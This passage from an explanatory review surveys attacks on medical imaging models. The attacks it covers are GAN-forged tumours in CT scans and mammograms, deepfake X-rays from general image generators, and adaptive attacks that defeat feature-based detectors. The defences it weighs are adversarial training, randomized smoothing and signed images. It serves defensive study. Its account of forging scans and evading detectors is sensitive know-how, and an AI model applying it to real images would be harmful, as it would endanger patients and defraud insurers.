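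Working on a small cube made this practical. A lung scan can contain 157 million points, far more than a GAN of that time could handle, but the cube has only 32,768. The program finds a suitable place, cuts out the cube, fills it, adds noise to match the grain of the scan and blends the result back in, with no manual retouching. For this disease, at least, the attack did not need a large dataset. The 888 public scans used for training contained only 169 nodules of the right size, which the team expanded to 11,323 examples by flipping, shifting and rotating them. Each GAN took 26 hours to train on one graphics card.

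The attack also needed neither the target model nor a surrogate. A forged tumour should fool any model that can recognise tumours, and a more accurate model will report it more reliably. The October 2026 review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* treats forged images as a separate problem from a model's misreading of a genuine image. Better classifiers help only with misreading, so forged images need other checks, such as cryptographic signatures.

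### Three radiologists and 100 scans

Mirsky and colleagues tested the forgeries on three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience, and on the lung cancer screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017. In all, the radiologists read 70 tampered and 30 authentic scans. For the first 80, they didn't know that anyone had tampered with anything. These are the diagnoses per patient, with the three radiologists' readings added together:

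| Scans in the blind trial | Radiologists | Screening model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authentic, healthy: read as healthy | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Authentic, cancer: read as cancer | 29 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Cancer added: read as cancer | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| Cancer removed: read as healthy | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |

The paper's introduction gives the radiologists' error rates as 99% for added cancers and 94% for removed ones, and its results section gives averages of 99.2% and 95.8%. The counts above give 99% and 90%. If nodules are counted instead of patients, the radiologists missed 95% of the removed ones. The paper also says the screening model was wrong on every tampered patient, but by the same counts it still reported cancer in four of the 30 scans with removals. These discrepancies don't change the main finding that the radiologists and the model read authentic scans almost perfectly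 and were wrong about nearly all the forged ones.

Only one radiologist noticed anything odd, some noise near a spot where a cancer had been removed. The radiologists' consensus was that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy and that all needed follow-up.

The team then explained the attack and asked the radiologists to find the tampering in another 20 scans, half of them forged. They still misdiagnosed 60% of the added cancers and 87% of the removed ones according to the introduction, though the results section gives 70% and 90%. By either set of figures, the warning helped with additions but did little for removals. The detailed results for removals are even worse. The radiologists recognised two out of 30 and wrongly suspected a removal at five of 23 untouched places. It makes sense that removals were harder to detect, since a radiologist can examine a suspicious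 tumour closely, but a removed one leaves only ordinary-looking lung.

The trial had only three readers, but Mirsky and colleagues argue that more would probably not have changed the results, because these three agreed so closely. That is reasonable for the blind trial, where the readers were diagnosing the scans. It is less convincing for spotting forgeries, where later studies found large differences between radiologists. The trial was also unlike ordinary screening, because half the scans in the blind part showed an apparent cancer and the readers were looking only for nodules.

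For a comparison without a GAN, the team had a program paste real tumours, cut from other patients' scans, into ten healthy ones. One of the radiologists compared these with ten authentic cancer scans and caught every forgery, but also judged three authentic scans to be fake. The pasted tumours cut through airways and had the wrong grain. Mirsky and colleagues contrast this with CT-GAN, which they say succeeds nearly every time. That comparison is unfair because the reader knew about the tampering in this test but not in the blind trial. The right comparison is with CT-GAN's 60% to 70% success rate after the warning, which is still far higher than that of pasting.

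### Deceiving a model and deceiving a reader

A forged image can deceive a radiologist into accepting it as genuine or into making the wrong diagnosis. The blind CT trial measured radiologists' diagnoses. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) asked radiologists whether each image was real and measured diagnosis only for the model.

The study used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had breast cancer confirmed by biopsy. The researchers trained a classifier, which reached an AUC of 82%, and two generators, one to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and one to remove it from those with cancer. They then forged a counterpart to each test image and counted how often the forgery changed a correct diagnosis. Removal succeeded in 42 of 44 cases (95.5%) and insertion in 209 of 319 (65.5%), for a total of 251 of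 363 (69.1%).

The gap between removal and insertion may come more from the classifier than from the forgeries. At the cut-off the team used, the classifier detected only 44 of the 74 real cancers, so it tended to call images healthy, which was also the result a removal was meant to produce. The AUC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the cut-off. Measured against the diagnosis each forgery was supposed to show, the AUC was 94%, compared with 82% on real images, so the classifier was better at telling forged signs of disease and health apart than real ones.

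Five breast radiologists then labelled 436 images, half of them forged, as real, not real or unsure. Next they studied 100 real mammograms, each shown beside its forged version and a picture of the differences, and repeated the test on new images.

| Reader (experience) | Forgeries caught, before → after training | Real images recognised, before → after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (14 years) | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
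| 2 (13 years) | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 3 (12 years) | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 4 (7 years) | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| 5 (under 1 year) | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the training helped the four more experienced readers with little or no downside. The table supports this only for Reader 3. Reader 2 caught more forgeries but also rejected more real images, which suggests that Reader 2 became more suspicious rather than more skilful. Readers 1 and 4 caught about as many forgeries as before, and Reader 5 caught fewer. The readers trained by looking at examples without any explanation, so a proper course might work better.

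The experiment can't show whether the forged cancers would have led radiologists to wrong diagnoses, because nobody asked them for a diagnosis. A radiologist could accept an image as genuine and still see no cancer in it. The images were also much smaller than the originals (1728×1408 pixels instead of up to 4096×3328), because GANs tend to become unstable at high resolution. So in 2021 Bortsova and colleagues still had a point about technical difficulty, at least for full-size mammograms.

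A pixel attack changes a model's answer without visibly changing the image for a human reader. Erasing a lesion can do the opposite, convincing the reader that the lesion is gone while the model's answer stays the same. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) reports this for models that answer questions about images. To check that the erasures really hid the lesions, specialists read 36 erased images from each editing tool, and a tool passed only if the majority reported a remaining lesion in none of them. A model that keeps reporting an erased lesion would frustrate an attacker trying to hide a tumour, but it has a serious fault, because its answer evidently doesn't depend on the part of the image that shows the disease.

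### After general-purpose image generators

CT-GAN and the mammogram forgeries both required someone to train a network for one disease and one type of image. In March 2025 OpenAI added an image generator to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, so users could request a medical image by describing it. By July, Taloni, Taloni and colleagues (2025), in *AI deepfake*, had used it to make retinal photographs that they called near-authentic.

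In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues (2026) tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them real and half AI-generated. The first set had 77 real X-rays of various body parts and 77 made with GPT-4o. The second had 55 real chest X-rays and 55 made with RoentGen, a Stanford model built for chest X-rays.

The radiologists viewed the first set of images without knowing the purpose of the study. They rated image quality, gave diagnoses and said whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17, or 41%, reported that some images were AI-generated. This figure counts the readers who noticed that fakes were present and doesn't measure how many fakes they could have picked out. Press accounts have blurred that distinction. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the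 journal, says that only 41% "spontaneously identified AI-generated images", which suggests that each reader sorted the images. The figure may also reflect whether readers knew such fakes were possible more than how well they could spot them, because 76% of the participants hadn't known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays, according to Blum (2026), in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*.

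Once the radiologists knew some images were fake, they told real from fake in the GPT-4o set with an average accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% and were unrelated to years of experience, though specialists in bones and joints did better than the others. On the RoentGen set the average was 70%. RSNA's release gives 62% to 78% as the range of individual scores, but the paper's abstract gives the same numbers as the confidence interval of the average, so individual scores probably varied more. The fakes often looked too perfect, with overly smooth bones, very straight spines and clean fractures that broke only one side of the bone.

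Four multimodal models did the same sorting. On the GPT-4o images, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time and GPT-5 83%, against 59% for Llama 4 Maverick and 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (57% in the press release). The two OpenAI models did much better than the other two, but even GPT-4o missed some of the fakes it had generated.

The radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on real and fake images alike, according to a summary in JUCM, an urgent care journal. This result got less attention but may be the most important for patient safety, because it means a fake fracture leads to a diagnosis of a fracture about as reliably as a real one does.

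An earlier experiment, *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), concluded from similar numbers that radiologists could still easily tell real X-rays from synthetic ones. Its radiologists correctly identified 86% of the real images and 74% of the synthetic ones, and 96.7% of all images when they voted. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a similar rate for another generator. The individual readers in these studies performed about as well as those of Tordjman and colleagues. The studies differ mostly in whether the researchers regarded one error in four as good or bad, and whether they let readers pool their answers.

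A majority vote among readers helps only if each reader catches more than half of the fakes. If three readers each catch 74% and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will catch 83%. If each catches 34%, the vote will catch only 27%.

The second case has now been demonstrated. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested two newer general-purpose generators, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview, on four radiologists. When the generators worked from a text description alone, the radiologists caught 56% of the fakes. When the generators were also given a real, normal X-ray and added the disease to it, the radiologists caught 34%, and only 30% of those made with gpt-image-2. The radiologists wrongly rejected 7.6% of the real images. They knew they were looking for fakes, though not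 that four out of five images were fake, so a busy radiologist who isn't looking for forgeries would presumably catch fewer.

A wholly invented X-ray belongs to no patient, and as Zhou and colleagues point out, a radiologist with the patient's earlier images and notes can often tell that something is wrong. Invented images are more dangerous where nobody has that history, such as when an image is attached to an insurance claim. Starting from a real X-ray keeps much of the patient's anatomy, which removes some of these clues. Wang and colleagues used X-rays from other people of the same age group and sex, and did not test whether the results would pass as a particular patient's next scan.

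For *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) used ten text-guided editors, including general-purpose ones from OpenAI and Google, to make about 60,000 forgeries by adding or removing disease in real chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro told real from forged with 69% accuracy, while a detector trained on such forgeries reached 99%. It is unclear how many of the forgeries would mislead a doctor. During production, an AI model judged whether each edit had worked, but only for one editor, and the team then reused that editor's instructions with the other nine.

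*Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) gives better evidence on quality, although it tests a specialised editor. Of 1,200 requests to insert a finding into a chest X-ray, 94.7% produced a valid edit, as did 92.3% of 1,200 requests to remove one. Blinded readers accepted 93.3% of a sample of 240. Requests to remove atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, had the lowest success rate, at 87.5%.

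Some of the difficulties that Bortsova and colleagues listed have eased. Anyone using a general-purpose generator no longer needs to train a model or gather data, and realism is no longer much of an obstacle for chest X-rays. Control over what changes has improved but is still imperfect. Three-dimensional scans remain harder to forge. Tordjman called synthetic CT and MRI "the logical next step", and CT-GAN, from 2019, edits only a small part of a scan with a purpose-built network. Pixel noise keeps one advantage when the attacker wants the model to fail while the image still looks right to the doctor. If the doctor has to believe the result, forging the anatomy is now often easier and more effective, since it requires neither access to the target model nor a surrogate that resembles it.

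## Detectors, robust training and guarantees

Most technical defences for medical models deal with small pixel changes. Some detect altered images so staff can set them aside, some train the model to give the right diagnosis anyway, and a few come with a mathematical proof. None can establish whether a convincing tumour in an image is real. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) argues that defences designed around pixel changes may be inadequate against attacks made with image generators.

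Many defences seemed highly effective until someone tried to defeat them. Testing a defence properly requires an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. Results against older attacks show only how well a defence works against attackers who don't know about it.

### Detecting altered images

A classifier reduces an image to a list of numbers, called features, before its last layer produces a diagnosis. Ma and colleagues found that attacks leave obvious traces in these features. Their simplest detector passed the features from the second-to-last layer to a random forest, which is a vote among many decision trees. It separated attacked from clean retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images with an AUC of at least 98.6% against FGSM, PGD and two other attacks.

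Another detector, kernel density, measures how much company an image has among the training images:

$$\mathrm{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z(x)$ is the image's list of features, $X_k$ is the set of training images with the diagnosis the model just gave, and $\sigma$ sets how similar features must be to count as close. The score is high if many of those training images have similar features and near zero if none do. This detector's AUC was above 99% in every test. On everyday photographs, such detectors often have AUCs below 80% against some of the same attacks.

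According to Ma and colleagues, medical images produce simple features, concentrated in a small part of the network's internal map, so even a slight distortion stands out. They also mapped which parts of an image drove the model's prediction. An attack on a photograph of a cat shifted the most influential region from the ear to the face, still part of the cat, but attacks on medical images shifted it from the lesion to regions unrelated to the diagnosis.

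A detector trained only on FGSM images recognised the other three attacks with an AUC of 100%. Ma and colleagues used the same underlying images for training and testing, which makes this result less impressive. A bigger problem is that none of the four attacks was designed to avoid detection. The team expected that better attacks could produce features indistinguishable from normal ones.

Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, showed why ordinary attacks are so conspicuous. Take a classifier with two diagnoses, 0 and 1, and an attacker who wants diagnosis 1. Let $z_i$ be one of the features in the second-last layer, and $w_{i0}$ and $w_{i1}$ the weights that connect it to the two diagnoses. The attacker's loss $J$ changes with this feature at the rate

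$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = (1 - p_1)(w_{i0} - w_{i1})$$

where $p_1$ is the current probability of diagnosis 1. The first factor is always positive and the second never changes, so every step of the attack pushes the feature in the same direction. After many steps, the features end up somewhere that clean images rarely reach.

An attacker can evade such detectors. Yao and colleagues designed an adaptive attack that changes the diagnosis while keeping the features typical of the diagnosis the attacker wants. With a perturbation budget of 1/256, it succeeded on over 99% of retinal photographs and 91% of X-rays. The table gives the AUC of five detectors before and after this adaptation.

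| Detector | Retina, ordinary attack | Retina, adaptive attack | X-ray, ordinary attack | X-ray, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.6% | 6.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Kernel density | 99.0% | 74.2% | 100% | 73.1% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 99.8% | 78.3% | 100% | 48.6% |
| Support vector machine | 99.5% | 28.6% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Neural network | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 31.8% |

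Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the average, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. Local intrinsic dimensionality uses the distances to an image's nearest neighbours. The last two detectors learn the difference between clean and attacked features from examples.

Even the detectors with an AUC above 70% would be little use in a clinic. When set to raise false alarms on 10% of clean images, the best detector in the table caught 41% of the adaptive attacks on retinal images. On X-rays, none caught more than 7%, which is worse than flagging 10% of images at random.

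The Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0%, whereas guessing would give 50%. It separated the attacked X-rays from the clean ones perfectly but ranked them the wrong way round. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the work, explains that the attack pushes features closer to the average than those of real images.

A detector that flagged images at both extremes might therefore have caught them. Reversing the Mahalanobis score would give an AUC of 93.6% on the retinal images and 100% on the X-rays. But this fix probably wouldn't last. When Yao and colleagues added their method to a different basic attack, the Mahalanobis AUC was 33% on retinal images and 22% on X-rays, so reversing it would give only 67% and 78%. An attacker who knew that the detector flagged both extremes could also aim for the middle of the normal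 range. Reversal also wouldn't help kernel density, whose AUC stayed near 74%.

The adaptive attacker in these experiments knew the classifier's parameters but not which detector was in use, so an attacker who knew both might have done more damage. Withholding the parameters helped the defender somewhat. When the attacker knew only the network's design and had four times the pixel budget, the ordinary attack changed 83% of the retinal diagnoses and the adaptive one 68%. Evading detectors therefore made the attack less effective at changing diagnoses, but the Mahalanobis AUC was still only 9%. The attack also worked on three-dimensional CT scans of brain haemorrhage, where the same detector went from 100% to 0%.

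Using several detectors together doesn't obviously solve the problem. Yao and colleagues compared their attack with four earlier adaptive attacks, each of which left at least one detector with an AUC above 85%. One designed to beat the kernel density detector cut its AUC on retinal images to 52% but left the neural network detector's at 95%. Yao and colleagues' attack made the features look normal in every layer of the target network, which brought the AUCs of all five detectors below 80% at once.

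### A detector that adds noise

In October 2026 Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a detector that doesn't look at features. It adds weak random noise to an image and checks how much the model's answer moves. Noise hardly affects the diagnosis of a clean image. An adversarial change is a finely tuned pattern, so noise of a similar or larger size disrupts it and the answer swings back towards the original diagnosis. If $t$ is the shift that noise causes in clean images, the detector raises an alarm at any shift larger than

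$$\theta = 2 \cdot \mathrm{std}(t)$$

The team tested three networks on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. Attacks could change a pixel by at most about 0.01, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.03. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of successful attacks and raised a false alarm on 3.0% of clean images.

However, the attacks were unusually easy to undo. Each stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, leaving the image just past the model's decision boundary, where a small change can move it back. Stopping early also keeps the features close to normal, which may be why the Mahalanobis detector, which the team used for comparison, did worse here than against the ordinary attacks in Yao and colleagues' work.

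Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska write that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against their method, because noise destroys information, but they report no attempt to craft one. The claim seems unlikely to hold. Finlayson and colleagues optimised their patches to work on average over random positions and angles, and an attacker could presumably optimise a pixel change to work on average over random noise. The detector is simple and needs no training, so it would be easy to test against such an attack.

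### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a detector that nobody can evade may be impractical if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 scan in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but raises false alarms on 1% of clean scans. In a million scans, it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 100 would be real. At the detection and false-alarm rates that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska report, there would be about 95 real alarms and 30,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 317 would be real.

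The attack rate of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration, and if attacks are rarer, the ratio of false to real alarms rises in proportion. For half the alarms to be real at this attack rate, the detector could raise a false alarm on only 1 clean scan in 10,000. Researchers seldom test enough images to measure a false alarm rate that low. The X-ray test set in the October 2026 study had 624 images, so a single false alarm would put the measured rate about 16 times too high.

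Whether 9,999 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after each one. If each alarm starts a security investigation, staff will soon ignore the alarms. If it only makes the software fetch the image from the scanner again and compare the two copies, the burden is small.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training tries to remove the weakness itself. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce within the budget:

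$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part attacks each training image $x$ with correct label $y$, using PGD to search the allowed changes $S$ for the $\delta$ that most increases the loss. The outer part trains the network as usual on the attacked image, still labeled $y$, and the process repeats with the updated network. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as a normal training step, so training with ten PGD steps takes roughly 11 times as much computation as normal training.

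In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) ran one of the more thorough medical tests. They trained models to identify three subtypes of kidney cancer and two subtypes of stomach cancer from tissue slides, then tested them on patients from other hospitals (249 for each cancer). They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares and learns how strongly each square should influence the others. The table shows the AUC without an attack and under PGD at three budgets.

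| Model | Clean | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney: ResNet | 96.0% | 91.9% | 74.9% | 42.9% |
| Kidney: ResNet, adversarially trained | 95.4% | 95.1% | 94.4% | 93.2% |
| Kidney: transformer | 95.8% | 94.4% | 90.8% | 82.7% |
| Kidney: transformer, adversarially trained | 93.8% | 93.2% | 92.2% | 90.6% |
| Stomach: ResNet | 78.2% | 38.0% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Stomach: ResNet, adversarially trained | 75.4% | 73.1% | 67.9% | 59.5% |
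| Stomach: transformer, adversarially trained | 73.7% | 72.4% | 69.9% | 65.7% |

Without special training, the transformer was much harder to fool than ResNet. Size and pretraining don't seem to be the reason, because BiT, a convolutional network with more parameters and more pretraining data, did no better than ResNet overall. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that the transformer's output was less sensitive to individual pixels and that its features kept the cancer subtypes further apart. They concluded that pathology should rely on transformers.

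The results support a weaker conclusion. After adversarial training, ResNet had the higher AUC on kidney cancer in every column, and the transformer was ahead on stomach cancer only at the two larger budgets. These results give developers who are willing to use adversarial training little reason to prefer either model. The advice makes more sense for developers who are unwilling to use it.

The budgets are also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, 0.0015 is less than half a brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit file, so saving the image in that format would erase the change, as it would Ma and colleagues' smallest changes. Every model failed at the next budget the team tested, 0.1, where attacks changed between 43% and 72% of the answers even after adversarial training. Finlayson and colleagues (0.02) and Ma and colleagues (mainly 1/255, or 0.004) used budgets between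 0.0015 and 0.1, so the comparison doesn't show whether transformers would have withstood their attacks.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues play down the failure at 0.1 because they place that attack strength at the threshold of human perception. But in their visibility test, a doctor noticed the changes only from about 0.19 for ResNet and 0.13 for the transformer. The test involved one doctor and three pieces of tissue, so neither figure is reliable, but they give no reason to dismiss an attack at 0.1.

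Within the small budgets, adversarial training held up well against attacks it had not used. At a budget of 0.0015, AutoAttack, a standard battery of white-box and black-box attacks, changed 49% of the ordinary ResNet's answers and 7% of the adversarially trained one's. For the transformer, the figures were 13% and 4%. The training did not protect against AdvDrop, which removes fine detail from an image instead of adding a pattern to it. At its highest setting, AdvDrop changed 56% of the ordinary ResNet's answers and 76% of the adversarially trained one's. For the transformer, the figures were 45% and 64%. Adversarial training protects against the changes in $S$, and there is no reason to expect it to help with others.

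### What a loss of accuracy costs patients

Adversarial training usually makes a model somewhat worse on clean images. On kidney cancer, ResNet's AUC fell by 0.6 points, which is less than the variation between repeated training runs, so the drop may not be real. On stomach cancer, its AUC fell by 2.8 points, which means it ranked about three more pairs of patients in every 100 in the wrong order.

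This loss of accuracy affects every patient, but only patients whose images are attacked benefit. If adversarial training stopped all 100 attacks in the same million scans but lowered accuracy on clean scans by one percentage point, it would prevent at most 100 wrong answers and cause about 10,000. If all errors count equally, the training breaks even only when about 1 scan in 100 is attacked, or when the loss of accuracy is about 0.01 percentage points.

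Simply counting errors is too harsh on adversarial training in some ways. An attacker might choose to cause the most harmful or most profitable errors, while many of the additional ordinary errors will be borderline cases that a doctor catches. Attacks may also be more frequent when they are easier to carry out. Still, these arguments can hardly close a hundredfold gap, and I expect most hospitals would be right to refuse a robust model that is noticeably less accurate. Adversarial training is easiest to justify where it barely reduces accuracy, as may have been the case for kidney cancer.

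### Provable guarantees

A model that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that holds against any attack, as long as the change to the image is small enough. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how large that change can be.

The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and returns the diagnosis that the classifier gives most often. If $f$ is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier $g$ is

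$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. Let $p_A$ be the share of noisy copies that get the most common diagnosis and $p_B$ the share that get the runner-up. Then no change shorter than the radius $R$ can alter the smoothed answer:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

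$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 99% becomes 2.33. "Shorter" refers to ordinary geometric length, the square root of the sum of the squared input changes. With only two diagnoses, the formula simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

Cohen and colleagues derived the guarantee from the worst possible original classifier. Among all classifiers that give diagnosis A to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, the easiest to fool has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For this classifier, shifting the image towards the boundary by a length $d$ lowers the share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a share of 99%, a shift of 0.25 lowers it to 91% and a shift of 0.5 to 63%. At about 0.58 it reaches 50% and the guarantee ends. Because the proof covers the worst case, it needs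 no assumptions about the real classifier, and adapting the attack to the defence gives no advantage inside the radius.

Unfortunately, 0.58 is short. Changing all 150,528 inputs of a 224×224 colour image by one brightness level is a change of length

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \frac{1}{255} \approx 1.52$$

The guarantee doesn't cover the 1/255 attacks that reduced the accuracy of Ma and colleagues' classifiers to nearly 0%. It would cover a change of one level (1/255) to about 15% of the input values, or a change of 0.38 levels to all of them.

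Raising $p_A$ doesn't close the gap, because the method can only estimate it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues calculated that certifying a radius of $4\sigma$, which is 1.0 with noise of 0.25, takes around 100,000 noisy copies even if the classifier gives the same answer on every one. Stronger noise extends the guarantee but obscures the image. On ImageNet, accuracy on clean images was 67% with noise of 0.25, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0. At a radius of 2.0, enough to cover a change of one intensity level in every pixel, the best smoothed classifier gave a correct and guaranteed answer for 19% of images.

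Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, so the certified radius can be larger. This doesn't help much against a fixed change per pixel, because doubling an image's width and height lets it tolerate about twice the noise but also doubles the length of a change of one intensity level in every pixel.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, which would be manageable for a few hundred scans a day, and an answer without a certificate took 0.15 seconds. The method abstains if no diagnosis wins clearly. An attacker can cause this with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, which in a clinic would create more work for doctors but not a wrong diagnosis.

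### Guarantees for medical images

Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, applied smoothing to the segmentation of organs and lesions. They first cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that works by removing noise. They used an existing model trained on everyday pictures, and it worked on X-rays too. Cleaning the copies let them use an ordinary segmentation network. Training the network on noisy images instead, as an earlier method did, lowered its Dice score for the lungs on clean X-rays from 97% to 91%.

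These are the guaranteed Dice scores for their best network on a collection of 247 chest X-rays:

| Structure | No noise, no guarantee | Radius 0.17 | Radius 0.34 | Radius 0.67 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lungs | 97% | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Heart | 94% | 93% | 91% | 87% |
| Collarbones | 93% | 78% | 63% | 28% |

The lungs and heart are large enough to remain visible under strong noise, but the noise and the cleaning erase much of the thin collarbones' outline. Skin lesions, which tend to fill much of a close-up photograph, still scored 77% at the largest radius. This pattern is worrying for diagnosis because an early tumour in a chest X-ray is smaller than a collarbone, though Laousy and colleagues did not test tumours. The scores are also slightly inflated because they exclude pixels on which the method abstained.

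The radii are again small relative to the size of the image. Changing every pixel of a 512×512 image by one level produces a perturbation with a length of about 2.0, even with only one value per pixel. The largest radius is a third of that length.

Smoothing is harder to apply to vision-language models because they answer in sentences, and two differently worded reports can mean the same thing. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses another program to sort the answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, or into groups with the same meaning. The guarantee then applies to the class or group rather than the wording, and it requires a limit on how often the sorting program is wrong. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies smoothing to a medical model that answers questions about images, taking the answer the model gives most often over noisy copies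 of the image. Neither approach changes how the radius is calculated.

### Recent tests with adaptive attacks

In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several defences for foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on huge numbers of tissue slides and then adapted to particular tasks. The seven main models were all vision transformers. One fixed pattern, which the team computed on UNI2-h, cut that model's accuracy at recognising tissue types from 97% to 12%. It also cut Virchow2's accuracy from 97% to 26% and Prov-Gigapath's from 96% to 49%, although the team computed it without access to either model. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

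The result from Wang and colleagues shows that choosing a transformer is not a sufficient defence. It is consistent with the findings of Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, whose transformers also failed at large budgets. Wang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 20, presumably brightness levels out of 256, which is about 50 times the largest budget at which the earlier transformers withstood attack.

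The team first tried blurring the images slightly, since the pattern consists of fine detail. This restored most of the accuracy but also removed detail that pathologists need, as scanning the slide through a much weaker lens would. The team then computed a new pattern that accounted for the blurring, and accuracy fell sharply again in all seven models.

Another defence, robustness tokens, adds a few trained inputs to a transformer to stabilise its features. It failed even against the original attack pattern, which was not adapted to the defence. UNI2-h's accuracy under attack rose only from 12% to 14%, and Prov-Gigapath's fell from 49% to 10%.

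Wang and colleagues did much better with a detector, a network trained to recognise their attack patterns. The larger of two versions caught 99.8% of altered images and falsely flagged 0.5% of clean ones. But it was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, as were the detectors that Yao and colleagues defeated, so I wouldn't rely on these figures against someone who designs a pattern to avoid it. The false-alarm rate is also for small tiles of tissue, so a clean slide with 1,000 tiles would produce about five false alarms on average. The software would therefore have to flag a slide only when many tiles looked suspicious, which should work against an attack that puts the same pattern on every tile.

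Adaptive attacks have beaten the feature-based detectors and blurring, but the noise-based detector and Wang and colleagues' network have not yet been convincingly tested against such attacks. Adversarial training has withstood strong standard attacks, though in the pathology experiments only against changes smaller than one brightness level. Randomized smoothing has a proven guarantee, but its radius is too small to cover the attacks that matter most. A developer could reasonably use adversarial training where it doesn't reduce accuracy and add a detector to catch careless attackers. Neither defense would justify letting a model diagnose unsupervised from images that an attacker could have altered.

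## Signed images, human checks and regulation

Detectors and robust training deal with an image's pixels. A hospital can also use digital signatures to check that the image a model receives is the one the scanner produced. This check catches a one-level brightness change as reliably as a forged tumour, and an attacker can't optimise an image to get past it. However, it covers only changes made after the scanner signs the image, and few hospitals use it.

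### How a scanner signs an image

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, a widely used one, always gives 256 bits, and changing one pixel by one brightness level gives a completely different result. When the scanner creates an image, it computes the hash $h$ and turns it into a signature $s$ with a secret number $d$, its private key:

$$s = h^d \bmod n$$

Here mod $n$ means the remainder after division by $n$. The receiving system, which may be a radiologist's workstation or the computer running an AI model, computes the hash $h'$ of the image it received. It then uses the scanner's public key, the numbers $e$ and $n$, to check that

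$$s^e \bmod n = h'$$

This works because raising a number to the power $d$, then to the power $e$, and taking the remainder after dividing by $n$ gives back the original number. With the toy values $n = 33$, $d = 7$ and $e = 3$, an image with a hash of 4 gets the signature 16, because $4^7 = 16{,}384$ leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. The receiving system computes $16^3 = 4{,}096$, which leaves 4, so the image passes. If someone alters the image and its hash becomes 5, the check fails, and the attacker can't produce a matching signature without $d$. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so working out $d$ from the public key should be infeasible. A certificate from an authority the hospital trusts confirms which scanner or manufacturer the public key belongs to.

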